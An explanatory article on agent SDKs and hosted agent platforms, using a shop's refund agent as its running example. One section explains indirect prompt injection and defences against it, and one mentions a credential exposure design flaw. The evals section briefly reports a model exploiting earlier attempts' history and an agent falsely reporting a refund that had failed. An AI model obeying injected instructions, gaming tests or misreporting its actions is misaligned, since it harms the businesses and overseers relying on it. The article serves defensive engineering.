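# Developer platforms and SDKs for building AI agents, and their security

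## What is an AI agent, and what does a developer platform add?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, receives their results and continues until a task is done. A language model is software trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own it can only produce text, so it can draft a reply to a customer whose parcel is late but can't find out where the parcel is. AI laboratories and cloud companies sell or give away toolkits for building agents, which can take such actions. Some of these toolkits are software development kits (SDKs), code libraries that developers build into programs they run themselves. Others are hosted agent platforms, where the provider runs the agent's supporting software and the computers the agent uses.

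The word "agent" is loosely defined. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users". The programmer Simon Willison called this definition "somewhat mushy" (Willison (2025), in *OpenAI API*). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an agent more narrowly in its developer documentation, as an application that completes a task by planning its own steps and calling tools. This excludes a bank's standing order, which would meet OpenAI's definition but doesn't choose each step based on the result of the last.

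Customer support is a convenient example, and vendors use it too. An online shop might have a support agent that can read tickets (customers' written complaints), look up orders and issue refunds. OpenAI's announcement included sample code for a similar agent, whose refund tool contained only a comment marking where the developer's refund logic should go and a line that reported success.

### One ticket, step by step

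The agent reaches the shop's systems through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from the model, with a tool's name and arguments, that ordinary software carries out. The software around the model, called the harness, sends text to the model, carries out the tool calls and keeps a record of what has happened. The agent loop is the repeated cycle of model output, tool call and tool result.

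Suppose a customer writes that her new kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Before the loop begins, the harness assembles a first prompt, the text that the model will continue. It contains the shop's instructions (be courteous, refund damaged goods up to $100, pass anything larger to a person), a description of each of the three tools, and the task, which is to deal with ticket 4127.

| Pass | What the model produces | What ordinary software executes | What the harness adds to the context |
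|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tool call to read ticket 4127 | A query to the ticket system | The call, and the customer's message in full |
| 2 | A tool call to look up the order number in that message | A query to the order database | The call, and the record: one kettle, $38, delivered Tuesday |
| 3 | A tool call to refund $38 on that order | A check against the $100 limit, then a request to the payment company | The call, and the payment company's confirmation |
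| 4 | A reply to the customer, with no tool call | Delivery of the reply, after which the loop ends | The reply, in case the customer writes back |

In the third pass, the shop's code transfers the money. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a tool's description and results but not its code, so the shop could change payment companies without changing anything on the model's side.

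Every pass also sends the whole history again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this for OpenAI's coding agent, where each new prompt is the entire old prompt plus whatever the last pass added. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each pass adds *k*, then *n* passes send *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 500 more per pass, the four passes of the kettle example send 11,000 tokens, while a hundred passes would send about 2.7 million. Providers reduce the expense by reusing earlier computation, which works only as long as the beginning of the prompt stays identical. A long-running agent can also fill the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle in one request.

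A credential is a secret, such as a password or an access key, that a program uses to prove it may use another system. The shop's harness needs one for the payment company. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent's code can reach. The kettle example didn't need one, but if the agent wrote a small program to add up a business customer's 300 returns, that program would preferably run somewhere without the shop's customer database. A sandbox may not cover all of an agent's tools. In Codex, Bolin notes, it applies to the built-in tool for running commands. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to outside tools and data, run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

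### Instructions and data in one stream

The customer's message is in the same context as the shop's refund rules from the first pass onward. Both are still there when the model produces the refund call in the third pass, so a stranger has written part of the input that determines what happens to the shop's money.

The prompt format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models shows how literally the two mix. The documentation includes a complete prompt for a question about the weather, in which the instructions, tool descriptions, user's question, model's reasoning, tool call and weather service's answer follow one another in a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each message starts and which role it has. When messages conflict, the roles rank from highest to lowest as follows: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The kettle complaint would therefore have the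 lowest rank. Other vendors assign roles differently. In Anthropic's interface, a tool result is returned in a message with the user role, inside a block whose type marks it as a tool result.

Ordinary software can attach the labels correctly every time, but their effect on the model's output depends on training. Training makes text with a low rank less likely to steer the model, but no mechanism rules it out, so the labels are not a permission system. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the model's input. A standard model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "refund" gets the same embedding in the shop's policy as in a customer's complaint. The model has to infer from the surrounding text whether the word belongs to an instruction or to material for processing.

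Developers have largely fixed a similar weakness in databases. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form's name field, and a poorly written program passes them to the database to execute. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such separation, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness. Attackers exploit it by hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

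That doubt may turn out too strong, because the missing distinction results from how current models are built, and some researchers have begun to build them differently. Zverev and colleagues applied a fixed mathematical rotation to the embeddings of all data tokens, so that the same word is represented differently in a document than in an instruction. Their test puts an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data, and a model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. On small open models, the rotation raised scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over versions that had only marker tokens and a written explanation of them. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues at IBM (2026) kept the architecture unchanged and trained two small models on 4.6 billion tokens of examples in which an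 instruction should be followed only if a special block refers to it by name. On two collections of known attacks, these models followed the planted instruction in 0.02 to 5.6 percent of attempts, compared with 53 to 100 percent for conventionally trained counterparts.

Those are large improvements, but attacks delivered through tool results, like the kettle complaint, still succeeded 5.6 percent of the time, the worst of the figures. A parameterized query, by contrast, blocks SQL injection by construction, whatever the input and however many attempts are made. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the labels in common use as useful engineering practice, but no "hard security boundary". The model will therefore usually follow a $100 limit in the shop's prompt, but the limit is only guaranteed if it is enforced in the code that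 calls the payment company.

### What the developer has to write

When Anthropic opened its models to outside developers in 2023, the interface took a prompt and returned a continuation, and customers built everything else. The interface has since added tool calls, but according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the model still returns one response per request, and the developer's program controls what happens next.

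The loop itself is easy to write. The sample code in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* handles a complete tool call and its result in a few dozen lines of Python, and repeating that until the model makes no more tool calls takes little extra code. But a response can also end because the model hit its output limit or declined the request, and a program that treats every ending as a finished answer will eventually send a customer one that is cut off. A bare loop also has no limit on how long it runs. Anthropic's Agent SDK lets developers cap both the number of passes and the spending, but it checks spending only after each response arrives, so the total can exceed the cap.

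Managing state is harder. The program must store the growing conversation, send it back with each request, and handle a full context window. The usual solution is compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary and loses some detail. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive compaction, and recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the SDK inserts into every request. The program must also recover from crashes. If the shop's server fails after the refund goes out but before the harness records it, a naive restart refunds the kettle twice.

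Tools can also fail, for example when the order database times out or the model supplies an order number that doesn't exist. Neither error should crash the program. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of an open-source toolkit, describes the common approach, in which the harness returns the error to the model as the tool's result so that the model can try something else. Retrying a lookup is harmless, but the developer has to make sure that retrying a refund can't pay the customer twice if the first attempt succeeded and only its confirmation was lost.

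A platform also provides permissions, which are enforced by code that inspects each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In Anthropic's SDK, the model receives a rejection message when a call is blocked, and it typically then tries another approach or reports that it can't proceed. The platform also keeps logs. If the shop discovers in March that it refunded the wrong people in January, somebody will want to see the trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's model outputs, tool calls and results.

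An SDK supplies most of this machinery, though how much varies. The small helper described in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* runs the loop, keeps track of the conversation and wraps errors, but the same page recommends a hand-written loop for developers who need human approval or custom logging. The shop needs approval for anything over $100, so it would have to write its own loop or use the larger Agent SDK, which has hooks for approval. With any SDK, the shop still has to supply its own refund policy, database queries and judgment about which customers to believe.

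An SDK also doesn't settle where the agent runs. A hosted agent platform handles that, but it is hard to design well. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a first design that put the harness, session log and sandbox in a single container, an isolated software package with its own file system. If the container failed, the session was lost. Model-written code also ran alongside credentials. To obtain the credentials, an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment. Anthropic then moved the harness and log out of the container. Credentials for outside tools now sit in a separate vault, and a go-between program fetches them when it makes a call, so neither the sandbox nor the harness ever holds them. If a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last entry.

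Maintenance is another reason to let the provider run the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early as its context window filled, so Anthropic added a workaround to its own harness. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and the workaround became unnecessary. A business that maintains its own harness has to notice such changes itself. The drawback of using the provider's harness is that the provider keeps the records. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* lists the service as ineligible for the company's zero-data-retention terms and for the agreement that American health-privacy law requires, which would matter a good deal to a business that handles health data, such as a pharmacy.

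### From frameworks to hosted services

The open-source projects LangChain and AutoGPT came first, in October 2022 and March 2023, when models returned only plain text and a harness had to extract the intended action from it. OpenAI added tool calling, which it called function calling, to its model interface in June 2023, and other providers followed. OpenAI released an experimental toolkit called Swarm in 2024, then replaced it with the Agents SDK in March 2025. It also launched the Responses API that month, which lets a single request cover several model outputs and tool calls. ITPro's *OpenAI wants to simplify how developers build AI agents* lists the launch among similar releases from Amazon's cloud division, Databricks and Workday. Anthropic made the harness of its coding agent, Claude Code, available for general use, renaming it the Claude Agent SDK in September 2025 (Anthropic's *Building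 agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025)). Some hosted services are older than these two SDKs. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which ITPro also mentions, was available by the end of 2024. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April, was still in beta in November. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview* says that "a single API call" provides an agent with its harness and sandbox.

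## What do the labs' toolkits provide for building and running agents?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer a code library for building agents and a hosted service for running them. OpenAI and Google have also offered visual builders, in which a user assembles an agent on screen instead of writing code. OpenAI's library is the Agents SDK, which it extended considerably in April 2026. Its hosted service, the Agents API, followed in September. Anthropic's library is the Claude Agent SDK, and its hosted service is Claude Managed Agents. Google's library is the open-source Agent Development Kit (ADK), which is part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. That platform replaced the Vertex AI service in April 2026 and also includes a hosted service called the Managed Agents API and a visual builder called Agent Studio.

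The products overlap a good deal, partly because all three companies reuse a coding agent's harness: Codex in OpenAI's Agents API, Claude Code in Anthropic's SDK and Antigravity in Google's Managed Agents API. The products differ more in which parts the customer runs and which the provider runs.

### The loop and its stopping rules

Each library runs essentially the same loop that dealt with the cracked kettle, which ends when the model replies without calling a tool. The libraries differ in what else can end a run. Anthropic's SDK has caps on passes and spending. In July 2026 OpenAI added a monthly spending cap for a whole organization or project, after which, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the affected requests return an error. This limits the shop's bill, but if one agent repeated the same order lookup all night, the project's cap would stop the shop's other agents too.

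Claude Managed Agents also has a rule based on quality, under which the agent grades its own work against the developer's written description of a good result and revises it until it passes. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* reports that in an internal test on one kind of task, generating structured files, the service's success rate was up to 10 points higher than that of an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. A model that grades its own work may again miss mistakes it missed while producing it.

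A failed tool doesn't have to end the run. Since version 0.8.0 of OpenAI's SDK, an error from a tool connected through MCP can go back to the model by default, and OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* describes a setting that stops the whole run instead. In the Agents API, some tools, such as the shop's refund function, run on the customer's own server. If that server is down, the agent can be left waiting for a result, according to OpenAI's *Architecture*.

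Google gives developers more control over the order of steps. ADK 2.0, released in May 2026, represents an agent system as a graph whose connections determine which step can follow which. Its engine handles both steps that the model chooses and steps that the developer has fixed (Virtualization Review, *Google I/O '26 Fills Out Enterprise Agent Stack with Managed Agents*). The shop could use a fixed connection to make sure that the agent looks up an order before refunding it. Gerstenhaber and Bachman (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*, recommend fixed paths for tasks such as compliance checks because the agents then follow them every time. However, developers have to foresee which paths will be needed.

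### Built-in tools

The standard tools come from coding agents. The Claude Agent SDK has Claude Code's tools for reading files, running commands and editing code, and OpenAI's SDK has a shell for running commands and a tool for changing files. Google's ADK provides an isolated environment for running commands and managing files. These tools are useful beyond programming, because contracts and sales reports are also files, and a short script is often the most reliable way to add up a column of numbers.

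The hosted services can also search or browse the web. OpenAI added computer use to the Agents API at its developer conference in September 2026, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* by the Chinese technology blog 赛博禅心 (2026). This lets a model operate a program from screenshots, using its buttons and menus as a person would. The shop might need this for a delivery company whose website offers no interface for other software. Google adds connections to its own search and map services.

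Each tool's description takes up room in the prompt on every pass. OpenAI's tool search reduces this by loading a description only when the agent needs the tool. A skill is a package of instructions for one kind of task, such as handling a damaged delivery, and the harness likewise adds its full text only when that task comes up. Both OpenAI and Google support skills, and Google has a catalog, in preview since May, where a company can share and govern them.

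Intermediate results also take up room in the context window. Suppose the shop's agent has to check 300 returns for a business customer and looks them up one at a time. With the figures used earlier (2,000 tokens at the start and 500 more per pass), it would send about 23 million tokens in total, because each pass repeats everything before it. Programmatic tool calling lets the model write a short program that makes all 300 lookups, adds up the amounts and returns only the total. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes this as a way to work through large volumes of data while bringing back only what matters. The saving is smaller if the provider reuses earlier computation, but the context window still stays nearly empty. The model never sees the individual records, though, so it can't notice an odd return unless the program checks for one.

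### Handoffs and subagents

The shop could put its rules for returns, complaints and product questions into one long prompt, or it could give each job to a separate agent with a short prompt. OpenAI's SDK supports two ways of connecting such agents. In a handoff, one agent passes the conversation to another, which then deals with the customer directly. The developer can instead offer the second agent as a tool, which the first agent calls for an answer while staying in charge of the conversation.

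It is less obvious how much of the conversation the second agent should receive, and OpenAI has changed the default twice. In November 2025, version 0.6.0 of the SDK started condensing the earlier exchange into a single message. Two months later, version 0.7.0 made this optional and turned it off by default. A returns agent would therefore have received the customer's messages separately, then as a recap, then separately again, without the shop changing its own code.

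ADK 2.0 makes the developer choose a mode for each subordinate agent. In chat mode, the subordinate takes over the conversation completely. In task mode, it can ask the user for clarification, but control returns automatically to the agent that called it. In single-turn mode, several subordinates can work in parallel without contacting the user. Google also uses the open Agent2Agent protocol to let an agent made in Agent Studio serve as a subordinate in a system written with ADK.

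A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Each subagent has its own context, which helps it stay on its assignment and can reduce the number of tokens sent. By the same arithmetic as before, a single agent that needs 100 passes sends about 2.7 million tokens, while four subagents with 25 passes each send about 800,000 in total. The main agent then needs a few more passes to combine their work. In OpenAI's sample code for the Agents API, an agent investigates why a web service is returning errors. It has subagents examine recent deployments, the errors and the service's dependencies, and no more than three subagents can run at once.

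This works because the three questions are separate. Each step in refunding one kettle depends on the last, so splitting the work up would only add messages between agents. Managed Agents can also run several agents together, although when Anthropic launched the service in April 2026, it restricted this feature to customers who requested access.

### Memory and context management

Developers used to handle compaction, the replacement of older messages with a summary, themselves. OpenAI began offering it on its servers in February 2026, and the Agents API now does it automatically as a session nears the context window limit. Developers can therefore build jobs that run for hours without writing code to shorten the history, but they have less control over which details the summary leaves out.

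Compaction helps within one session. To carry information into later sessions, an agent needs memory, a store of notes outside the conversation that the harness can retrieve. Google's Memory Bank generates these notes from conversations. Payhawk, which makes business spending software, uses it so that an agent can recall how a particular employee usually files expenses. In OpenAI's SDK, the developer controls when the software creates memories and where it stores them.

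Anthropic also offers a scheduled process it calls dreaming, which runs between sessions. It reviews past sessions and existing memories, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and edits the memories based on what it finds. Anthropic presents this as a way for agents to improve over time. That may well be true, but the edited memories can be wrong, and their text goes into later prompts. If the shop's agent once granted a late return as a favor and the process turned that into a rule, later sessions would start with the mistaken rule, and the session that explains it might be months old.

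### Workspaces

OpenAI's April 2026 update gave its SDK direct support for sandboxes, where agents can work with files, and built-in connections to seven companies that rent them out, including Cloudflare, Modal and Vercel. The update also introduced the manifest, a description of what an agent's workspace should contain. A manifest can copy in local files, name a folder for results and connect storage from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Cloudflare. The same manifest works with each sandbox provider, so a developer can try an agent on a laptop and later move it to rented machines.

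The sample agent in OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) compares two years of a company's financial results. A program creates a folder with one file, a table of the company's revenue, operating income and cash flow for both years. The manifest places this folder in the sandbox under the name "data", and the agent's instructions are to answer only from files in that folder and to cite them. Ordinary software acts on the manifest, so the manifest determines which files the workspace starts with. But following the instructions depends on the model, which could still add something it learned in training.

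Managed Agents instead divides the setup into agents, environments and sessions. An agent is a configuration that includes a model, a prompt, tools and guardrails (checks that can block or flag inputs or outputs). An environment describes the sandbox, including its installed software and network access rules. A session is one run of an agent in an environment, with its own sandbox. The shop could use one environment for both its returns agent and its bookkeeping agent, and run thousands of sessions without redefining the agents or the environment. Google's Managed Agents API gives each agent a temporary Linux environment, and developers can describe the agent in plain text files instead of code.

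Some agents need no workspace. The kettle agent only reads tickets, looks up orders and makes refunds, all through the shop's own systems. OpenAI lets such an agent run with the environment set to "none". This removes the sandbox, shell and file tools, so the shop has less to secure.

### Saved state and recovery

A machine may well fail during a run of many hours. OpenAI's SDK can keep an agent's state outside the sandbox and take snapshots of it. If the container fails or expires, the SDK starts a new one and continues from the last checkpoint. Managed Agents already uses the event log to let a new harness take over from a crashed one, and it also saves the container when a session goes idle. Google's Agent Runtime, the part of its platform that runs finished agents, maintains their state for days. Developers can attach their own identifiers to its saved sessions, so the shop could file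 the conversation about the kettle under the customer's account number.

Restoring an agent from a snapshot doesn't undo its actions in other systems. If the snapshot was taken just before the kettle refund, the agent could issue the refund again, so the shop's payment code still has to catch duplicates.

With the Agents API, a company can store an agent's model, instructions and tools and reuse them, but each session copies these settings when it starts, so later changes apply only to new sessions. According to OpenAI, an update request can't change the instructions or tools of a session already under way. Suppose the shop lowers its refund limit from $100 to $50 by editing the stored instructions. If a customer opened a conversation the day before, the agent in that conversation would still have the $100 limit. If the shop sets the limit in its own payment code instead, a change applies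 to all customers at once.

### Deployment

Developers who build an agent with a library have to find a server for it, keep it running through long tasks, add capacity when demand rises and monitor what happens. The Claude Agent SDK helps with monitoring by exporting its records in a standard format that common monitoring software can read. A hosted service takes over the rest of this work. With the Agents API, a developer specifies the model, tools, environment and task in one request, and OpenAI does everything else. OpenAI rates the effort of integrating an agent as low with the Agents API, medium with the Agents SDK and high with the Responses API, its general interface to the models.

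Hosting also affects how long a customer waits for a response. If every session has to start a container before the model can begin, the customer has to wait for the container. Managed Agents starts the model immediately and the container alongside it, or skips the container if the agent never needs one. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the median wait for the first token by roughly 60 percent and the slowest waits by more than 90 percent.

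Hosting fees are modest. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour while a session is running, plus the usual price of tokens. The hourly fee comes to about a tenth of a cent for a ticket that takes one minute, or $57.60 for an agent that works nonstop for 30 days. OpenAI doesn't charge for the Agents API itself, but it bills for tokens, some tools and its sandboxes.

The cloud companies also sell a middle option, in which the customer writes the harness and the provider supplies the machines. According to Google Cloud's *Build with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Google's Agent Runtime accepts agents built with ADK, LangChain, LlamaIndex and other open-source frameworks. The blogger dgallitelli has compared the several arrangements Amazon offers under its AgentCore and Bedrock names. With AgentCore Runtime, the customer supplies a program containing its own agent loop and can use any model. With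 AgentCore Harness, the customer supplies only a configuration, and Amazon runs the loop using Strands Agents, its open-source toolkit. Amazon also runs OpenAI's harness for customers who want OpenAI's models within Amazon's cloud, a service the two companies announced as Bedrock Managed Agents. Microsoft had a similar range in late 2025, with the open-source Agent Framework as a library, Foundry Agent Service for hosting and Copilot Studio as a visual builder.

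A company with many agents also has to know which ones exist and what each is allowed to access. OpenAI introduced Frontier for this purpose in February 2026. It lets organizations build and manage agents with appropriate guardrails and access to data, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Platform to Help Companies Deploy ‘AI Coworkers’* (2026). Google's platform has a registry of approved agents and tools for the same purpose.

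### Who controls the code, the data and the computers

| | Library | Hosted service | Visual builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer makes | A program | A configuration, plus any tools of its own | A diagram or a form |
| Who runs the agent loop | The customer | The provider | The provider, unless the customer exports the design as code |
| Who keeps the record of each session | Usually the customer | The provider | The provider |
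| Where the agent's commands run | On computers the customer chooses | In the provider's sandbox or, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in the customer's | Usually on the provider's computers |
| Examples | Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, ADK | Agents API, Claude Managed Agents, Managed Agents API | Agent Builder, Agent Studio |

With all three, the text of every prompt goes to whichever company runs the model. A shop that uses a library therefore controls the storage and computers, but the kettle complaint still goes to another company unless the shop also runs the model.

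The same point limits what a customer gains by connecting its own sandbox to a hosted service. Anthropic states that the agent's code, files and network traffic never leave the customer's environment. But Anthropic still runs the harness, and the model can only work with results it receives. OpenAI's setup guide asks customers to let their sandbox exchange "commands and results" with an OpenAI address. A clinic could keep its patient database on its own machines this way, but the rows the agent reads would still go to the provider.

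According to its *Agents API* documentation, OpenAI does not offer its zero-data-retention option for the service, even when the customer provides the sandbox. For this service, OpenAI offers to keep data in only one specific region, the United States. A European business that must store its data in Europe would have to use the SDK or another provider.

A library has drawbacks of its own, mainly upkeep. OpenAI (2026) released version 0.26.0 of its Agents SDK on November 24, roughly the eightieth release of the year, or about one every four days. The leading zero means that the interface is still changing rapidly, and a change in the middle number can break programs that use it. A customer can stay on an old version but will then miss later fixes. OpenAI publishes the SDK under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy and modify the code, and the SDK works with more than a hundred models from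 other companies. Anthropic's SDK comes under the company's commercial terms, which also apply when a customer builds a product for its own users.

When OpenAI released the new Agents SDK in April 2026, it argued that each existing kind of toolkit has a drawback. Frameworks that work with any model are flexible but don't make full use of the best models. SDKs from the model makers are closer to the model but often don't show developers enough of the harness. Hosted services are easier to deploy but restrict where agents run and how they reach sensitive data.

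OpenAI had a commercial interest in its claim about general frameworks. Its own SDK, one of the alternatives, is free, but every agent built with it on OpenAI's models brings in revenue from tokens. The announcement also came just a week after Anthropic launched Managed Agents, which happened on April 8 according to Runloop, a company that rents out sandboxes. OpenAI offered no measurements to support the claim. Anthropic's 10-point gain doesn't settle the matter either, because it came from a comparison with a standard prompting loop, not a competing framework. The claim is still plausible, because OpenAI and Anthropic both adjust their harnesses as their models change, and a framework for a hundred models can't follow each of them so closely. But the categories are less separate than the argument suggests, since the Agents SDK comes from a model maker and also works with other companies'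 models.

In September 2026, five months after criticizing hosted services, OpenAI opened one of its own, the Agents API, in which it controls the harness. The product addresses part of the earlier criticism, because customers can choose where commands run and can read the harness's code, which OpenAI publishes. The concern about sensitive data still applies, given the limits on retention and location, and this supports part of OpenAI's April argument.

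All three hosted services were also labeled beta or preview, so a business that builds on any of them has to expect the provider to make changes. The Agents API opened as a public beta, Google still listed its Managed Agents API as a preview in August, and Managed Agents remained in beta in November.

### AgentKit and the end of Agent Builder

OpenAI's Agent Builder, a visual canvas for designing agents, lasted about a year. The company launched it on October 6, 2025, as part of AgentKit, a set of tools that OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) presented as a replacement for the "fragmented tools" developers had been using. Its other tools were Connector Registry, which gave administrators a single panel for managing links to data sources such as Dropbox and SharePoint, and ChatKit, a ready-made chat window that a company could place in its own website or app. OpenAI also expanded Evals,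 its existing service for testing models and agents.

Users of Agent Builder connected boxes on the canvas, which OpenAI's *Node reference* calls nodes, to set the order of steps. The picture in the launch announcement showed a customer service system much like the one the kettle shop might want. A guardrail checked the incoming message for attempts to get around the model's rules. An agent then classified the request, and a branch sent it to one of three other agents, which handled returns, customers thinking of leaving, and requests for information. A final guardrail checked the answer for invented facts. Other nodes could search files, connect to outside tools or wait for a person's approval.

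People who don't write code can check such a diagram. The shop's refund manager could see where approval happens and object if it comes too late. Ramp, a financial software company that tried the product early, said the canvas kept its product, legal and engineering staff "on the same page". But a process with many exceptions soon needs many boxes.

On June 3, 2026, less than eight months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close Agent Builder and Evals. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evals would become read-only on October 31, and both products would shut down on November 30. The launch announcement still showed the November date two days before the planned shutdown. These notices all predate the deadline, so they don't confirm that the shutdown happened.

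OpenAI gave no reason for the decision. It recommends the Agents SDK for anything that should stay in code and Workspace Agents for work that is easier to describe in ordinary language. Classmethod, a Japanese IT company, describes Workspace Agents as no-code agents that run inside ChatGPT and are meant for teams. Judging only by these replacements, OpenAI may think that diagrams, which lie between programs and written descriptions, become less useful as models get better at following descriptions and writing programs. Google seems to disagree, since it relaunched its visual builder in April 2026 and lets users export a design from Agent Studio to ADK when they need more control.

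Of AgentKit's other parts, ChatKit remains available, and the closure notice doesn't mention Connector Registry. But ChatKit's recommended setup relied on Agent Builder, with OpenAI running the agent behind the chat window. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant explained that customers would now have to run the agent themselves with the Agents SDK, and warned that they could export their existing workflows only while the Agent Builder dashboard was still up. Customers who had chosen Agent Builder to avoid running their own software would have had six months to make the change.

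## How are agents tested and improved before and after release?

An agent that correctly refunds a customer for a cracked kettle may still get the next support ticket wrong, because a model's output varies from run to run and customers' messages vary even more. Developers therefore use evals, repeatable tests that score an agent on a set of tasks, and run them again after every change.

### The improvement cycle

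The cycle starts with traces. Suppose a trace from the shop shows that a customer mentioned two orders and the agent refunded the wrong one. A developer turns that ticket into a task with a copy of the message, a test database containing both orders, and a rule that success means a refund on the second order and nothing else. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures and writing a known correct solution for each to prove that the task is solvable. The set also needs tickets where the agent should refuse, because an agent that refunds everybody would score well on valid claims alone.

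The developer then runs the agent on every task several times, each time from a fresh copy of the database, because data left over from earlier runs can distort the results. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the history of earlier attempts. After grading, the developer reads the traces of the failures to find out whether the prompt, a tool, the model or the test itself was at fault. The developer then makes a change and runs the whole set again, because a new rule about double orders, for example, might break the handling of late deliveries.

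Repeated attempts also show how consistent the agent is. If it succeeds at a task 75 percent of the time, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42 percent.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle at the financial company Nubank, where an agent answers customers who ask where their new card is. The first version could only search help articles or transfer the customer to a person. Over ten further versions, the team added a step-by-step routine, delivery tracking and the ability to reissue a card. They used evals to reject weak versions and started each new one with 1 percent of traffic. Customer satisfaction eventually rose by 37 percentage points, and the share of customers who needed no human rose by 29 points. Handing the hardest cases to people can't explain these gains, because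 fewer customers reached a person.

Customers were more satisfied with versions of the agent that failed fewer evals. This suggests that testing before release can help predict customer satisfaction, although the evidence comes from eleven versions of one agent. Switching to a stronger model also required retesting. When the team moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer data before replying until they added an explicit instruction to do so.

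### The answer, the outcome and the trace

An eval can grade the agent's final answer, the resulting state of the shop's systems, or the whole trace. Three runs of the kettle ticket show the difference.

| Run | Final answer | Payment record | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Your refund is on its way" | $38 refunded | The agent read the ticket, looked up the order and refunded its price |
| B | "Your refund is on its way" | No refund | The refund call returned an error, and the agent replied anyway |
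| C | "Your refund is on its way" | $38 refunded | The agent read the ticket and refunded the amount the customer named, without looking up the order |

A grader that reads only the answer passes all three runs. The payment record shows the problem in run B, but only the trace shows the problem in run C, where the refund was correct only because the customer was honest. If the next customer claims $95 for a $38 kettle, the same agent will pay $95, which is under the $100 limit.

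Agents often find valid routes that nobody foresaw, and strict grading of traces can mark these as failures. Anthropic therefore advises developers to grade the result instead of the path where they can. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" one flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, though an airline might also call that a failure. Yet Anthropic's own sample eval for a refund requires certain tool calls, including an identity check. A test can be consistent with both the advice and the sample if it requires only the steps that matter, such as an order lookup before any refund. The shop can also enforce that lookup in its payment code, which would make run C impossible.

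### Graders and their errors

Graders written as code are fast, cheap to run, and produce the same result every time. They suit questions such as whether the payment record shows $38. Their typical error is rejecting a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where one grader required 96.124991… and marked "96.12" wrong. After Anthropic fixed this and several other faults and used a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95 percent.

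A model can grade qualities that code can't, such as whether a reply was polite and clear, by comparing the reply with a written rubric. But model graders tend to favor longer answers and answers from their own model, and their verdicts can change with the rubric's wording. At Nubank, three analysts labeled each test conversation, and the majority decided the final label. In an eval about checking delivery data, a model grader with a short handwritten prompt matched the analysts 58 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for always choosing the more common label. Automated rewriting of the grader's prompt raised its accuracy to 73 percent.

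Developers can also check whether graders agree with each other. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, then 80 percent agreement gives a κ of 0.6. In another Nubank eval, the rewritten prompt raised κ between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini from 0 to 0.745, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.95. The new prompt was clearly less ambiguous, but graders can agree on a wrong answer, and GPT-4.1-mini matched the analysts in only 82 percent of these cases.

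Human experts set the standard for the other graders, but they are slow and expensive, get tired, and disagree. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. Human reviewers therefore mostly label a sample, which developers use to check the model graders.

### Changing the prompt or the model

Developers can automate the step from failed evals to a better prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) describes the method that Nubank used on its graders. The program keeps a pool of prompts, starting with the developer's own. In each round, it picks a prompt that has the best score so far on at least one task and runs the system with it on a few training tasks. A second model uses the traces, scores and any written feedback to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same tasks, the program adds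 it to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set. When the budget runs out, the program selects the prompt with the highest average validation score.

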